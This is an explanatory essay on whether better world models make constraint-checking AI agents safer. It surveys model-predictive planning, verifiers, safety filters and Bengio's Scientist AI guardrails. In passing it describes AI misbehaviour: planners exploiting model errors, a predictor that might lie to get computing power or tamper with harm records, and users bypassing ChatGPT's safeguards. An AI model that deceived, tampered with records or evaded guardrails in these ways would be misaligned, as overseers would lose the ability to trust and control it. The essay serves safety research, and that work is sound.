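# Does a better world model make a constraint-following agent safer?

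## The claim and the agent it is about

A world model is the part of an AI agent that predicts what will follow from an action. An agent that has one can predict the outcome of a plan before acting on it. Several groups of researchers want to rely on this ability to make agents safe. Their consequence-checking agents would predict the results of each candidate plan and reject any plan predicted to violate a constraint. A constraint is a condition the agent must not violate while it pursues its task.

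A better world model can help a constraint-following agent avoid harm. For example, a robot that accurately predicts where a pedestrian will be in three seconds can stay out of her way, but it may fail to if its prediction is wrong. The world model is only one part of the agent, though, and "better" and "safer" each have several meanings, so an improvement in one sense may not be an improvement in another.

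### The loop

Picture a delivery robot, a knee-high cart that takes parcels along city pavements. Its task is to reach the customer's door quickly. Its constraint is that it must not hit people, and no amount of saved time pays for a collision. Several times a second, the robot goes round this loop:

1. It observes. Cameras and other sensors yield an estimate of the present state: the robot's own position and speed, a parked van, a woman with a pushchair six metres ahead.
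2. It proposes a plan. The planner is the search procedure that proposes plans and picks the one with the best predicted result. It might start with "pass the woman on the left at walking pace".
3. It predicts. The world model takes the present state and the first action and returns a next state, then takes that state and the second action, and so on up to the horizon, the number of steps ahead that the agent predicts. Ten steps of half a second make five seconds.
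4. It tests the predicted states against the constraint. Predictions are uncertain, so the test needs a risk threshold, the highest predicted probability of a violation at which a plan is still allowed. If the threshold is one in a million and the model puts the chance of contact at one in 50,000, the plan fails.
5. It searches on or acts. After a failure the planner tries something else, perhaps slowing down behind the pushchair. Among the plans that pass, the robot takes the fastest, carries out its first action and returns to step 1 with fresh observations.

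In symbols, let $s_0$ be the present state, $a$ a plan, $H$ the horizon, $\delta$ the risk threshold and $M$ the world model. The agent picks the plan with the lowest predicted task cost among those for which

$$P_M(\text{contact with a person within } H \text{ steps} \mid s_0, a) \le \delta.$$

The subscript shows that this probability comes from the world model, and the agent has no access to the true probability. But a violation is a breach of the constraint in the real world, whatever the model predicted.

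Sometimes no plan passes, so the designers have to decide beforehand what the robot does then. Stopping, the obvious fallback, is also an action, and it is a bad one if the robot is in the middle of a tram line. The designers also have to choose carefully how far ahead to test each plan, because a plan can pass a five-second test and still leave the robot with no safe move at the sixth second.

Control engineers already know this procedure as model-predictive control. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun (2022) dates their field's use of such forward models to the 1950s. The recent proposals differ in that the agent learns its world model, as Dawid and LeCun (2023) point out in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*.

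A system separate from the agent that proposes the plan can also make the prediction and run the test. A predictive guardrail forecasts the consequences of an agent's proposed action and warns or blocks before the agent carries it out. The guardrails in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) take in the situation so far, a candidate action and a list of constraints. They return a verdict on whether a future state within a given horizon is risky, the constraints they expect the agent to break, and a written rationale. Yoshua Bengio told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his Scientist AI, a predictor without goals of its own, could serve as a guardrail around untrusted agents.

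### LeCun's architecture

LeCun is the best-known advocate of building the whole agent around the loop. He won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was chief AI scientist at Meta, and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

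His 2022 paper divides the agent into modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, an actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module assigns each predicted state a numerical cost, which is higher for worse states. The actor revises the sequence to lower the total cost, sends the first one or first few actions to the motors, and starts again. The agent also stores states and their costs to later train a "critic", a component that estimates future costs without running the full simulation.

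LeCun wants one part of the cost module, the intrinsic cost, to stay fixed, because the agent's behaviour could drift if learning or outside modification changed this cost. It would register things like overloads on a robot's body or dangerous heat. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), an outline from a few months earlier, also lists violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints.

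LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture, calls these fixed terms guardrail objectives and defines them as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". A separate task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. The guardrails apply to every state along the predicted path, so a plan in which the delivery robot runs over somebody's foot scores badly even if the robot reaches the door. Where the future is uncertain, the agent can plan for the average case or the worst case. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides of the Brown lecture, keeps this scheme and says the guardrail objectives "implement safety constraints".

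Whether they are constraints in the strict sense is less clear. In the 2022 paper the planner minimises a sum of costs, and a sum forbids nothing. Suppose the delivery robot pays 1 for each second of delay and 10,000 for hitting someone. A shortcut that saves five seconds and adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a collision costs 1 in expected collisions and saves 5 in delay, so the robot takes it. A risk threshold of one in a million would have ruled it out. A large enough penalty behaves much like a hard limit, but somebody has to choose the penalty, and in the 2022 design a further module, the configurator, sets the weights of the cost terms for each task. (The essay *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* goes further and locates a hard, unsolved problem in the intrinsic cost itself.)

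The 2022 design also has a reactive mode, in which a trained policy maps the perceived state to an action without using the world model or the cost. LeCun includes this mode because planning takes a lot of computation. The agent plans a task carefully, then trains the policy to imitate the result. An agent in this mode does not check the consequences of its actions, so a better world model can help it only by improving the plans its policy learns to imitate.

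### Why LeCun thinks this is safer than a language model

In a lecture at Brown in April 2026, LeCun complained that almost none of the currently popular AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions. He called that "a very bad way to produce an action" and added that "it might be dangerous". According to his slides, agents based on large language models go from state to action with no way to predict the effect, whereas a planning agent uses a world model to predict consequences and searches for actions that accomplish the task.

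A second argument is that safety should come from the system's design rather than from fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of wanted behaviour. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun asks for systems that are controllable and safe "by design", and contrasts this with the fine-tuning he says is used for language models. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, he says the weakness of fine-tuning is the long tail of questions outside the training set. Developers can train for the common questions, but there are always others, and on those the system may produce nonsense. A guardrail objective does not depend on the designers having thought of the situation, because the agent computes it afresh for every plan, including plans for places it has never been.

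The argument has merit, but it mostly shifts the long-tail problem to the world model. A learned world model has a training set too, and the guardrail can act only on the states that the model predicts. The contrast with language models is also less sharp in practice than on the slide. Researchers already fit language-model agents with predictive guardrails, and LeCun grants that some language models now generate many candidate answers and select among them, which he calls a very primitive form of search.

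### Guaranteed safe AI

A separate group of researchers proposed similar components, drawing on formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a world model; a safety specification, which describes mathematically what effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which supplies either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it breaks it. The AI system itself can remain a black box, trained by any method, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs meet the specification.

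They explain that without a world model, a verifier can check only the relation between a system's inputs and its outputs, for example that the delivery robot never commands more than six kilometres an hour. To check that nobody gets hurt, it needs the relation between inputs and outcomes, which only a world model supplies. One of their examples, a household helper that must clean, fetch things and move safely around people, is close to the delivery robot. Its world model covers the various layouts of homes. For a self-driving car, they add monitors that check during the drive whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system with fewer rules for when they do not.

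The resulting guarantee holds relative to the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple estimate of how much model error weakens it. If a policy provably meets its specification over $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, then one should expect the policy to meet the specification in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. In this case, a better model gives a stronger guarantee. Over a hundred steps, the bound is about 90% if the error chance per step is one in a thousand, and about 99% if it is one in ten thousand.

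Yet where feasible, they want the model to overestimate what could go wrong, not simply to be as accurate as possible. They suggest, for instance, that a model might represent a person by a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must check. A model that allows the woman with the pushchair to step in any direction predicts her movements less accurately than one that has her walking straight on, but it may well be safer to plan with.

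### The claim, stated exactly

LeCun compares agents that predict with agents that do not. A stronger claim is about two versions of the same consequence-checking agent, one with world model $M$ and one with a better model, $M'$. Both have the same task, planner, risk threshold and constraint. Let $V(M)$ be the real probability that the agent with model $M$ breaks its constraint over some stretch of work. The claim is that $V(M') \le V(M)$ whenever $M'$ is better than $M$.

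In its narrow reading, the claim is about accidents, which are constraint violations that happen because the agent's world model failed to predict them. For example, a robot's model predicts that a pedestrian will keep walking, but she stops to tie her shoe and the robot runs into her. Most people have this reading in mind, and it is the easiest to believe.

A wider reading of the claim counts all violations, including those that happen when the agent accepts a predicted risk because it is below the threshold. If the robot accepts plans with a one-in-a-million risk, then over enough plans it will hit someone, even if every forecast is sound. For the claim to hold on this reading, a better model has to reduce the total number of these violations and accidents combined.

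The widest reading of the claim is about total harm, which the formula no longer captures. Total harm includes harm the constraint doesn't cover, such as when a robot that never touches anyone forces a cyclist into traffic. It also depends on how much people use the robots. If better prediction halves the number of collisions per trip and the operator responds by sending out five times as many robots, the city has two and a half times as many collisions.

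### What counts as a better model

Developers usually report a model's average error on typical data. Its worst-case error is its error in the state and action where it is most wrong. Average error can fall while worst-case error rises. Suppose the robot's model misplaces pedestrians by 10 centimetres in 9,990 of 10,000 situations, and by two metres in the other ten, where a child runs out from between parked cars. The average error is about 10 centimetres. A new version reduces the error to 5 centimetres in the ordinary situations but misplaces the child by three metres. This roughly halves the average error, to about 5 centimetres, but increases the worst-case error by half.

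A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 1% probability happen about 1% of the time. This matters here because the risk threshold acts on a stated probability. But calibration alone is not enough, because a calibrated model may not distinguish dangerous trips from safe ones. If one trip in 10,000 ends in contact, a model that gives every trip that same risk is calibrated overall, even though it rates a trip past a school gate the same as one down an empty lane. A robot using this model would reject every plan at a threshold of one in a million and accept every plan at a threshold of one in a thousand.

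*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of threats to robots that plan in this way, accordingly lists fidelity to the world's dynamics, compliance with constraints and calibration of uncertainty as separate properties. LeCun, in his conversation with Manyika, also wants future systems to predict how reliable their own predictions are. He wants this for learning, so that a system can try actions whose outcomes are uncertain, observe the results and correct its model, but for a cart among pedestrians the same uncertainty is a reason to hold back.

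### Where the claim can fail

A better model might not lead to fewer violations, and the problem could arise at four places in the loop. The first is prediction, if the model improves on ordinary traffic but the collisions come from cases like the running child. The second is the search, because a planner that compares thousands of routes may choose one that the model overrates, which is called model exploitation. The third is the risk threshold, which determines whether the robot uses its better predictions to keep more distance from people or to go faster through a tighter gap. The fourth is the constraint. Engineers have to turn "Do not hit people" into a test on predicted states, and if they write it as "no reading on the bumper sensor", a better model will only give the planner better predictions of that sensor's readings.

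## When more accurate predictions do prevent violations

The best argument that a better world model makes a constraint-following agent safer is a theorem that limits how far a plan's real risk can exceed its predicted risk. The limit depends on the model's error, so as the error shrinks, the agent becomes about as safe as it predicts. Results from robot experiments are mostly consistent with this, although few of the experiments vary only the model's quality.

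### A ceiling on the real risk

The theorem is about models that give probabilities for the next state. A model's error is the total variation distance between its predicted distribution and the true one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the delivery robot's model gives a 3% chance that the woman with the pushchair stops within the next half second, and the true chance is 5%, the distance is at least 0.02.

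Let $\delta$ now stand for the model's error instead of the risk threshold: in every state and for every action, the predicted and the real distributions of next states are at most $\delta$ apart. Then, for any plan of $T$ steps,

$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{violation within } T \text{ steps}) \le P_M(\text{violation within } T \text{ steps}) + T\delta.$$

The proof compares two robots, one in the real world and one in the model's world, that start in the same state and follow the same plan. When two distributions are at most $\delta$ apart, we can draw one state from each so that the draws agree with probability at least $1-\delta$. The robots are therefore in the same state after one step with at least that probability. As long as they are together they take the same action, and the argument repeats, so they are still together after $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^T$. If the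 real robot hits someone, either the two robots never separated and the model's robot hit someone too, or they separated at some point. The probability of the first case is at most the predicted risk, and the probability of the second is at most $1-(1-\delta)^T$, which is never more than $T\delta$.

Suppose a 50-step plan, which takes the delivery robot 25 seconds, has a predicted risk of 1%. If $\delta$ is 0.001, the real risk can be as high as 1% + 50 × 0.1% = 6%. If $\delta$ is 0.0001, it can be at most 1.5%. Reducing $\delta$ further brings this upper bound closer to 1% but never below it, because the model predicted that 1% risk and the threshold allowed it. Longer plans need much better models. An hour of driving has 7,200 steps, so $\delta$ must be about one in 720,000 to keep the error term at 1%. Dalrymple and colleagues' estimate of $(1-\epsilon)^n$ is the same argument for a plan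 with no predicted risk.

Because $\delta$ is a worst-case error, the bound holds for whichever plan the search picks, however many plans it compared. A small average error does not guarantee this. Suppose a model is exact in 999 of 1,000 situations, but in the last one it predicts an empty pavement where a child is certain to step out from between two vans. Its average error is 0.001, the same as in the first calculation. If the fastest route goes past those vans, the planner will choose it, with a predicted risk of zero and a real risk of 100%.

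The theorem is also weaker than the claim. A smaller $\delta$ lowers the upper bound on violations, but the actual number can be anywhere below that bound. A robot whose crude model predicts that every pedestrian is about to step into its path may never collide with one, even though the model's $\delta$ is large. In that case, a more accurate model can't reduce collisions.

Nobody can measure $\delta$ for a learned model of a street, because a discrepancy of one in 10,000 shows up only about once in 10,000 trials of one action in one state, and the robot rarely meets the same state twice. Total variation distance can also be large even when the error is harmless. If a pedestrian is certain to be two metres away and the model predicts with certainty that she will be two metres and one centimetre away, the distance is 1, the largest possible. Engineers usually handle small errors like this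 with a safety margin.

### What a verifier adds

A verifier helps with the first of the two terms on the right-hand side of the bound, the predicted risk. An agent that estimates this risk by simulating a few hundred futures can miss a rare one. A verifier instead provides a proof or a firm bound that covers all the futures in the model. Where neither is feasible, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of the bound that converges as the verifier gets more computing time.

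A verifier offers more than testing, which covers only the cases somebody tried. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

The second term remains, because the proof holds only relative to the model. If the model of a home leaves out the dog, a household robot can still hurt the dog despite a flawless proof that it injures nobody. Their definition therefore requires the model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. This requirement is hard to meet, partly because the world changes in response to the machines. In one of their examples, a self-driving car has a good record over a million miles, but then human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. They use the example to argue against testing, but a proof that relied on the drivers' old habits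 would fail in the same way.

### Agents that plan around predicted costs

For learned models, the evidence that more accurate predictions prevent violations comes from experiments. Many of these are in safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward while keeping a second signal, called the cost, under a limit. For example, the cost might be 1 for every step in which a robot touches an obstacle.

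*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), an influential early system, adds predictions of cost to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model from camera images and practises inside it. One version is close to the consequence-checking loop. It samples about 500 action sequences of 15 steps, predicts the reward and cost of each, sets aside those over the cost limit, refines the best of the rest over six rounds and carries out the first action. Another version trains a policy inside the model, with a cost penalty that adjusts during training.

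They tested it on five tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated courses on which robots reach targets, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. The version with the trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe agent with a world model, and its violation score was 94.3% lower. In a car-racing game that adds 1 to the violation score for each step with a skidding wheel, it averaged 0.04 per episode, against 580.1 for DreamerV3. Its reward was less than 2% lower. On a harder racetrack the violation scores were 0.43 and 56.4, and its reward was about a fifth lower.

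The striking DreamerV3 comparisons are weak evidence that more accurate predictions prevent violations. DreamerV3 ignores the constraint, so they mainly show the effect of adding one to an agent with a world model. The comparison with LAMBDA is fairer, though the two systems differ in many ways besides model accuracy.

The runs in which Huang and colleagues kept the task the same and changed the world model are more telling. SafeDreamer's model compresses each camera image into a latent state, a short list of numbers, and learns to reconstruct the image from it. The cost did not fall when they removed the reconstruction training, and it fell further when they enlarged the latent state. They conclude that a model that accurately predicts safety-related states is more likely to bring the cost to zero.

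But a planner that used the true simulator, in effect a perfect world model, still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles, because it looked only 15 steps ahead and had no estimate of the costs after that.

Safety also depends on which facts a model predicts accurately. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that safety "cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone". Two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely, and a model trained mainly to predict reward may discard that difference. This would explain why reconstruction helped SafeDreamer, since a latent state that can reproduce the whole image has to retain information about the obstacles in it.

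Later systems rely on the model more selectively. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, achieved near-zero violations on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with an agent that can fall back on a separately trained safe policy. The agent carries out the planner's action only if, by its learned estimates, that action would earn at least as much reward as the safe policy's choice and cause no more constraint violations. *CAPSULE* (2026) combines an ensemble of learned models with corrections from control theory. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it had the fewest violations of the methods compared. TRPO-Lag, a standard method without a world model, had the most violations and earned more reward because it did not keep to the constraint.

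World models can also prevent violations during training, when an agent makes the most mistakes. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), an agent that learned in a real car-racing game drove on the grass for roughly 50,000 steps during training. Agents that trained entirely inside a learned simulator had no such steps, because they didn't drive in the real game while training. This count excludes the driving that produced the simulator's own training data.

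### Filters that work in a latent space

A planner like SafeDreamer's pursues the task and avoids violations at the same time. A safety filter only prevents violations. It lets another controller, or a person with a joystick, drive the robot, and takes over when the next action would lead to a violation. Older filters needed equations for the robot and its surroundings, and nobody has such equations for objects like a bag of sweets. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) replaced the equations with a world model learned from images.

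Their filter has two learned parts besides the model. A classifier gives each latent state $z$ a number $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the failure has already happened. A value function $V(z)$ then estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it does its best from now on:

$$V(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\},$$

where $z'$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$. A negative value means that the robot will fail whatever it does. If the value after the proposed action is above a small margin, the filter lets the action through, and otherwise it substitutes the safest action it knows. This helps with the problem of a plan that passes a five-second test and leaves no safe move at the sixth second. In one simulated run, a robot arm bumped two blocks, which had fallen over by step 28. The classifier detected the failure only then, but the value function had turned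 negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

In that task the arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. It toppled one in 36% of 50 trials without the filter and in 20% with it. Another filter, SQRL, used the same world model and classifier but did worse. It had violations in 28% of trials at a loose setting and 22% at a strict one, where the robot also failed to finish the task in 70% of trials. So even with the same predictions, the number of violations depends on how the agent uses them.

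The team also tested the method on a real robot arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles. They deliberately trained its controller on grasps that tend to spill. The controller spilled in 11 of 15 runs alone and in 4 of 15 with the filter, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. The samples are small, but the effect is large. The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours but failed on two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer and move differently. The team suspects that the image encoder represented all the bags similarly, while the part of the model that predicts motion had only learned how a Skittles bag behaves.

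*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) used a similar block task with 1,000 starting positions. Failures fell from 41% without a filter to 30% with the plain latent filter, and to 20% with one that also avoids states where the model is uncertain. But that last filter left more attempts unfinished, 8% instead of 1%.

Other groups are extending the method. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user change the constraint while the robot is running, and *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies a filter to Unitree's G1, a walking humanoid.

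### The same constraint with a better or worse model

Most of these experiments compare a filter with no filter, but the claim is about a better model versus a worse one. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of that claim in *V-OCBF*, where a simulated vehicle had to avoid a fixed obstacle. They learned a barrier function, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, directly from recorded drives. The controller uses a model of the vehicle's motion only to work out how each action would change the barrier, so they could swap the model without changing the barrier, the task or the constraint.

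The agent avoided violations in 99.52% of episodes using the vehicle's true equations and in 98.28% using a model learned from the recorded drives, so violations rose from about one episode in 200 to one in 58. This fits the claim, though the difference is small and each figure varies by about half a percentage point either way. The test was also easy, with one stationary obstacle and recorded drives from the same setting.

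Safety also depended on how the model was used. When Tayal and colleagues trained the barrier itself with the learned model's predictions, the share of safe episodes fell to 94.64%, a larger drop than replacing the true equations caused. They attribute the drop to training on predictions for actions that the recorded drives did not contain.

Nakamura and colleagues made a similar comparison with a simulated car. They tested two controllers from 250 starting states where a safe path existed. The controller with the true state and equations stayed safe in 98.4% of cases, and the one with a world model learned from images stayed safe in 96%. Yet the learned version wrongly classified only 0.3% of states as safe, compared with 1.1% for the version with the true state. It also raised more false alarms.

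A bad model can make a filter too cautious in other ways. Training the car's model on data with no right turns made the filter reject states from which a right turn would have saved the car. More data would make such a filter more permissive, but it wouldn't reduce collisions because there would be none to prevent. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a cart balances a pole. As the agent gathered data, the region where its model was reliable grew, and the filter restricted the agent less.

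How far ahead an agent should predict also depends on the model's accuracy. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), predicting five steps ahead made agents markedly less safe on tasks with simulated point and car robots, but not on a set of speed-limit tasks. The paper's explanation is that a longer horizon improves safety if the model is accurate enough, but otherwise the added error outweighs the benefit of looking further ahead. The $T\delta$ term also grows with the number of steps, since each one adds another chance for the prediction to be wrong.

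In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) provide the most direct evidence that prediction errors cause failures. They had a robot arm tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and counted a run as a failure if the tomato landed outside. They replayed recorded motions under four filters, across 480 runs. In conditions like those of the training data, every filter prevented a significant number of failures. Then they made the arm jerk the tomato out of the pan, a movement the model had not learned to predict. The constraint was unchanged, but the plain latent filter now prevented hardly any failures.

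The paper's own filter continued to work. At each step it compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one inferred from the new camera images. The larger the recent prediction errors, the wider the range of possible next states it checks, and it rates the action by the worst of them. When the model received out-of-date images instead, this filter still rescued many runs, and the best of the other filters rescued 50% fewer.

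Their method has a much weaker guarantee than the $T\delta$ bound. With the settings they used on the robot, and if new runs resemble the calibration runs, there is at least a 75% probability that the prediction error exceeds the filter's allowance on at most about 45% of the steps in a long run. The tomato can fall during any step where the error exceeds the allowance. The method improved on the plain filter by measuring how wrong the predictions were and acting more cautiously when the errors grew, not by making the predictions more accurate.

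## Predictors built only to estimate the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to build a predictor that only estimates probabilities, including the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and to use it to veto the actions of other AI systems. Their approach extends the worst-case check in Cao and Bansal's filter from possible next states to theories of how the world works. Two of their papers make the most ambitious theoretical case that better prediction goes with greater safety. In the first, they bound the real risk of an action when a predictor weighs its theories correctly. In the second, they argue that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that conceals harm.

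### A committee of theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If they vote on whether an action is harmful, the majority may overrule the member who is right. It is safer to go by whichever member predicts the most harm, because the true probability can't be higher than that. But a large enough committee will always include somebody who expects disaster, so the rule must also account for how plausible each theory is.

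Bayes' rule supplies the weights. Each theory $\tau$ starts with a prior probability $P(\tau)$. After some data $D$, its posterior probability is proportional to its prior times the probability it gave to those data:

$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D).$$

Each theory also gives a probability of harm, $P(H \mid x, \tau, D)$, for a proposed action in its context $x$. The world model here is the whole weighted collection of theories.

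The simpler of their two main results needs four conditions. The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the theories form a countable list, no two of them are the same distribution, and the true theory $\tau^*$ is on the list with a prior above zero. The guardrail picks the cautious theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. Then, with probability 1, there is a number of observations after which it is always true that

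$$P(H \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le P(H \mid x, \tilde\tau, D).$$

This works because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior. From then on, a false theory can have a larger product only by predicting more harm than the true one. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, since its actions affect what it sees next. In that case the posterior may never settle on the truth, but it is unlikely to fall very far: with probability at least $1-\eta$, the true theory's posterior never drops below $\eta$ times its prior. The general rule uses this fact. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a share $\kappa$ of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. Let $K$ be the set it keeps. If $\kappa < \eta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\eta$, at every time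 and for every action,

$$P(H \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le \max_{\tau \in K} P(H \mid x, \tau, D).$$

This bound holds from the first observation, but it still requires the true theory to be on the list, and the designers have to choose $\kappa$ without knowing that theory's prior.

### Three theories about a parked van

Suppose the delivery robot is considering a route close past a parked van. It has three theories about the street, which are that it is quiet, that it is busy, and that there is a school nearby. Somebody steps out from behind the van on 1% of passes under the first theory, 10% under the second and 50% under the third. One in ten of these encounters ends in contact, so the risk of contact per pass is 0.1%, 1% or 5%, depending on the theory. The robot starts by giving the three theories equal probability. It then waits and watches other traffic go past the van, and nobody steps out.

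For the general rule, let $\eta$ be 5%. The true theory has a prior of one third, so $\kappa$ must be below 0.0167, and the designers choose 0.016.

| Passes with nobody stepping out | Posterior: quiet / busy / school | Average predicted risk | Rule for independent data | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 2.0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 60% / 38% / 2% | 0.54% | 1% | 5% |
| 6 | 63% / 36% / 1% | 0.47% | 1% | 1% |
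| 25 | 92% / 8% / 0% | 0.18% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 44 | 99% / 1% / 0% | 0.11% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After five passes, the rule for independent data puts the risk at 1%. If there is a school nearby, the real risk is 5%, so the bound is too low. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that the bound will hold eventually. The general rule still includes the school theory after five passes and drops it after the sixth. Six such passes in a row next to a school have a 1 in 64 chance of happening, which is within the 5% chance of failure that the designers accepted.

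A robot with a risk threshold of 0.5% would have to wait for the 44th pass under the general rule. If the street is quiet, the real risk of a pass was 0.1% all along, so what the robot learned let it go and raised its risk from zero to 0.1%, rather than preventing a collision. If there is a school, somebody soon steps out, and the robot gives more weight to the school theory and stays where it is.

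### Tests on an exploding slot machine

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The machine explodes and ends the game if a reward exceeds a limit, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. The agent learns how the arms pay out as it plays, for up to 25 rounds. The researchers ran 10,000 games with each guardrail.

One guardrail used the true theory, which it would not normally have. With a strict threshold it prevented nearly all explosions, but with a threshold of 10% the agent often died. If each of 25 actions carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

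The general rule's performance depended heavily on its cut-off, $\kappa$. With a small $\kappa$, it kept many theories and rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With a medium $\kappa$, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With a large $\kappa$, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

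As long as records of harm are correct, a theory that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when somebody records it fit the data equally well, so more data cannot show which is true. With a small enough $\kappa$, the general rule is likely to keep both theories, so an agent could avoid tampering with the records if tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

The paper ends with open problems. A full theory of the world is too large to compute with, a neural network can only approximate the posterior, and an agent might learn to find loopholes in the approximation.

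### Someone claimed it, or it is true

Bengio's later design, Scientist AI, which the nonprofit LawZero is developing, replaces the explicit list of theories with a neural network trained to approximate the posterior. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes this network, the Predictor, as a "queryable" network of theories. The Predictor takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

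Most of what people write about the world consists of claims, many of them false. A model that learns to imitate this text learns to predict what a person would say. Asked whether the delivery robot is safe, it might repeat the answer in the manufacturer's brochure. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes marking "someone claimed x" differently from "x" throughout the training data. Direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a claim made by a certain source at a certain time. If the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the training data record only that the Society wrote this.

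The Predictor then has to explain the records. Whenever it explains why somebody claimed x, it must consider the hypothesis that x is true and give it a probability. A user can later ask about x itself instead of what people would say about it. The designers expect true facts to be useful in explaining the records because one fact can explain many separate reports, but they say experiments need to check this assumption. They specify what the marking must achieve but don't give a complete algorithm for it.

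### Training that ignores the effects of predictions

The second part of the design concerns rewards. A predictor trained with rewards for being right in the future could do better by changing the future. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that such a system might lie to get more computing power or to make the world easier to predict.

Scientist AI's training must therefore be consequence-invariant, meaning it may score the Predictor on how well its answers match the posterior given a fixed dataset, but never on what happens when people use those answers. The Predictor can still learn to forecast those effects, for instance that announcing a bank's collapse would cause a run on the bank, but it gets no reward for causing or preventing them.

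The formal definition uses relabellings of the future. Let $\sigma$ be any relabelling that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as one that swaps heads and tails in every future coin toss. A predictor $Q$ is consequence-invariant if

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

for every such $\sigma$. A training process is consequence-invariant if it is exactly as likely to turn one predictor into another as to turn the relabelled version of the first into the relabelled version of the second. A process that rewarded heads would fail this test. The exact posterior passes it, as Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove.

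The protection has gaps. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the released prediction influences the direction. A consequence-invariant predictor can steer the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. It can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because the symmetry would make it steer equally towards −5. The definition also has no effect on anything the past already determines.

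Self-fulfilling predictions are a separate difficulty. If voters trust the Predictor, whichever candidate it names may win because of the prediction. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* recommends an oracle that ignores the consequences of its own prediction, since choosing the answer that is best for humanity would bring back the problem that oracles were meant to avoid. Scientist AI instead predicts what will happen if the system releases a given prediction. The scaffold, ordinary program code around the Predictor, then chooses among the predictions that would remain accurate if released, using criteria that people can inspect.

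### The guardrail's threshold

The scaffold also asks the Predictor about harm. Before it releases an answer $q$ in context $c$, it compares the probability of a harmful event $H$ if it releases the answer with the probability if it withholds it. It withholds the answer when

$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{withhold}) \ge \alpha.$$

Here $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds of the event, and $\alpha$ is the threshold. A guardrail with $\alpha = 0.5$ withholds an answer that would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, because the excess log-odds are about 0.69. It allows an answer that would raise the probability from 50% to 60%, an increase a hundred times larger in percentage points, because the excess log-odds are only about 0.41. Designers therefore need to consider the background risk when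 they set the threshold.

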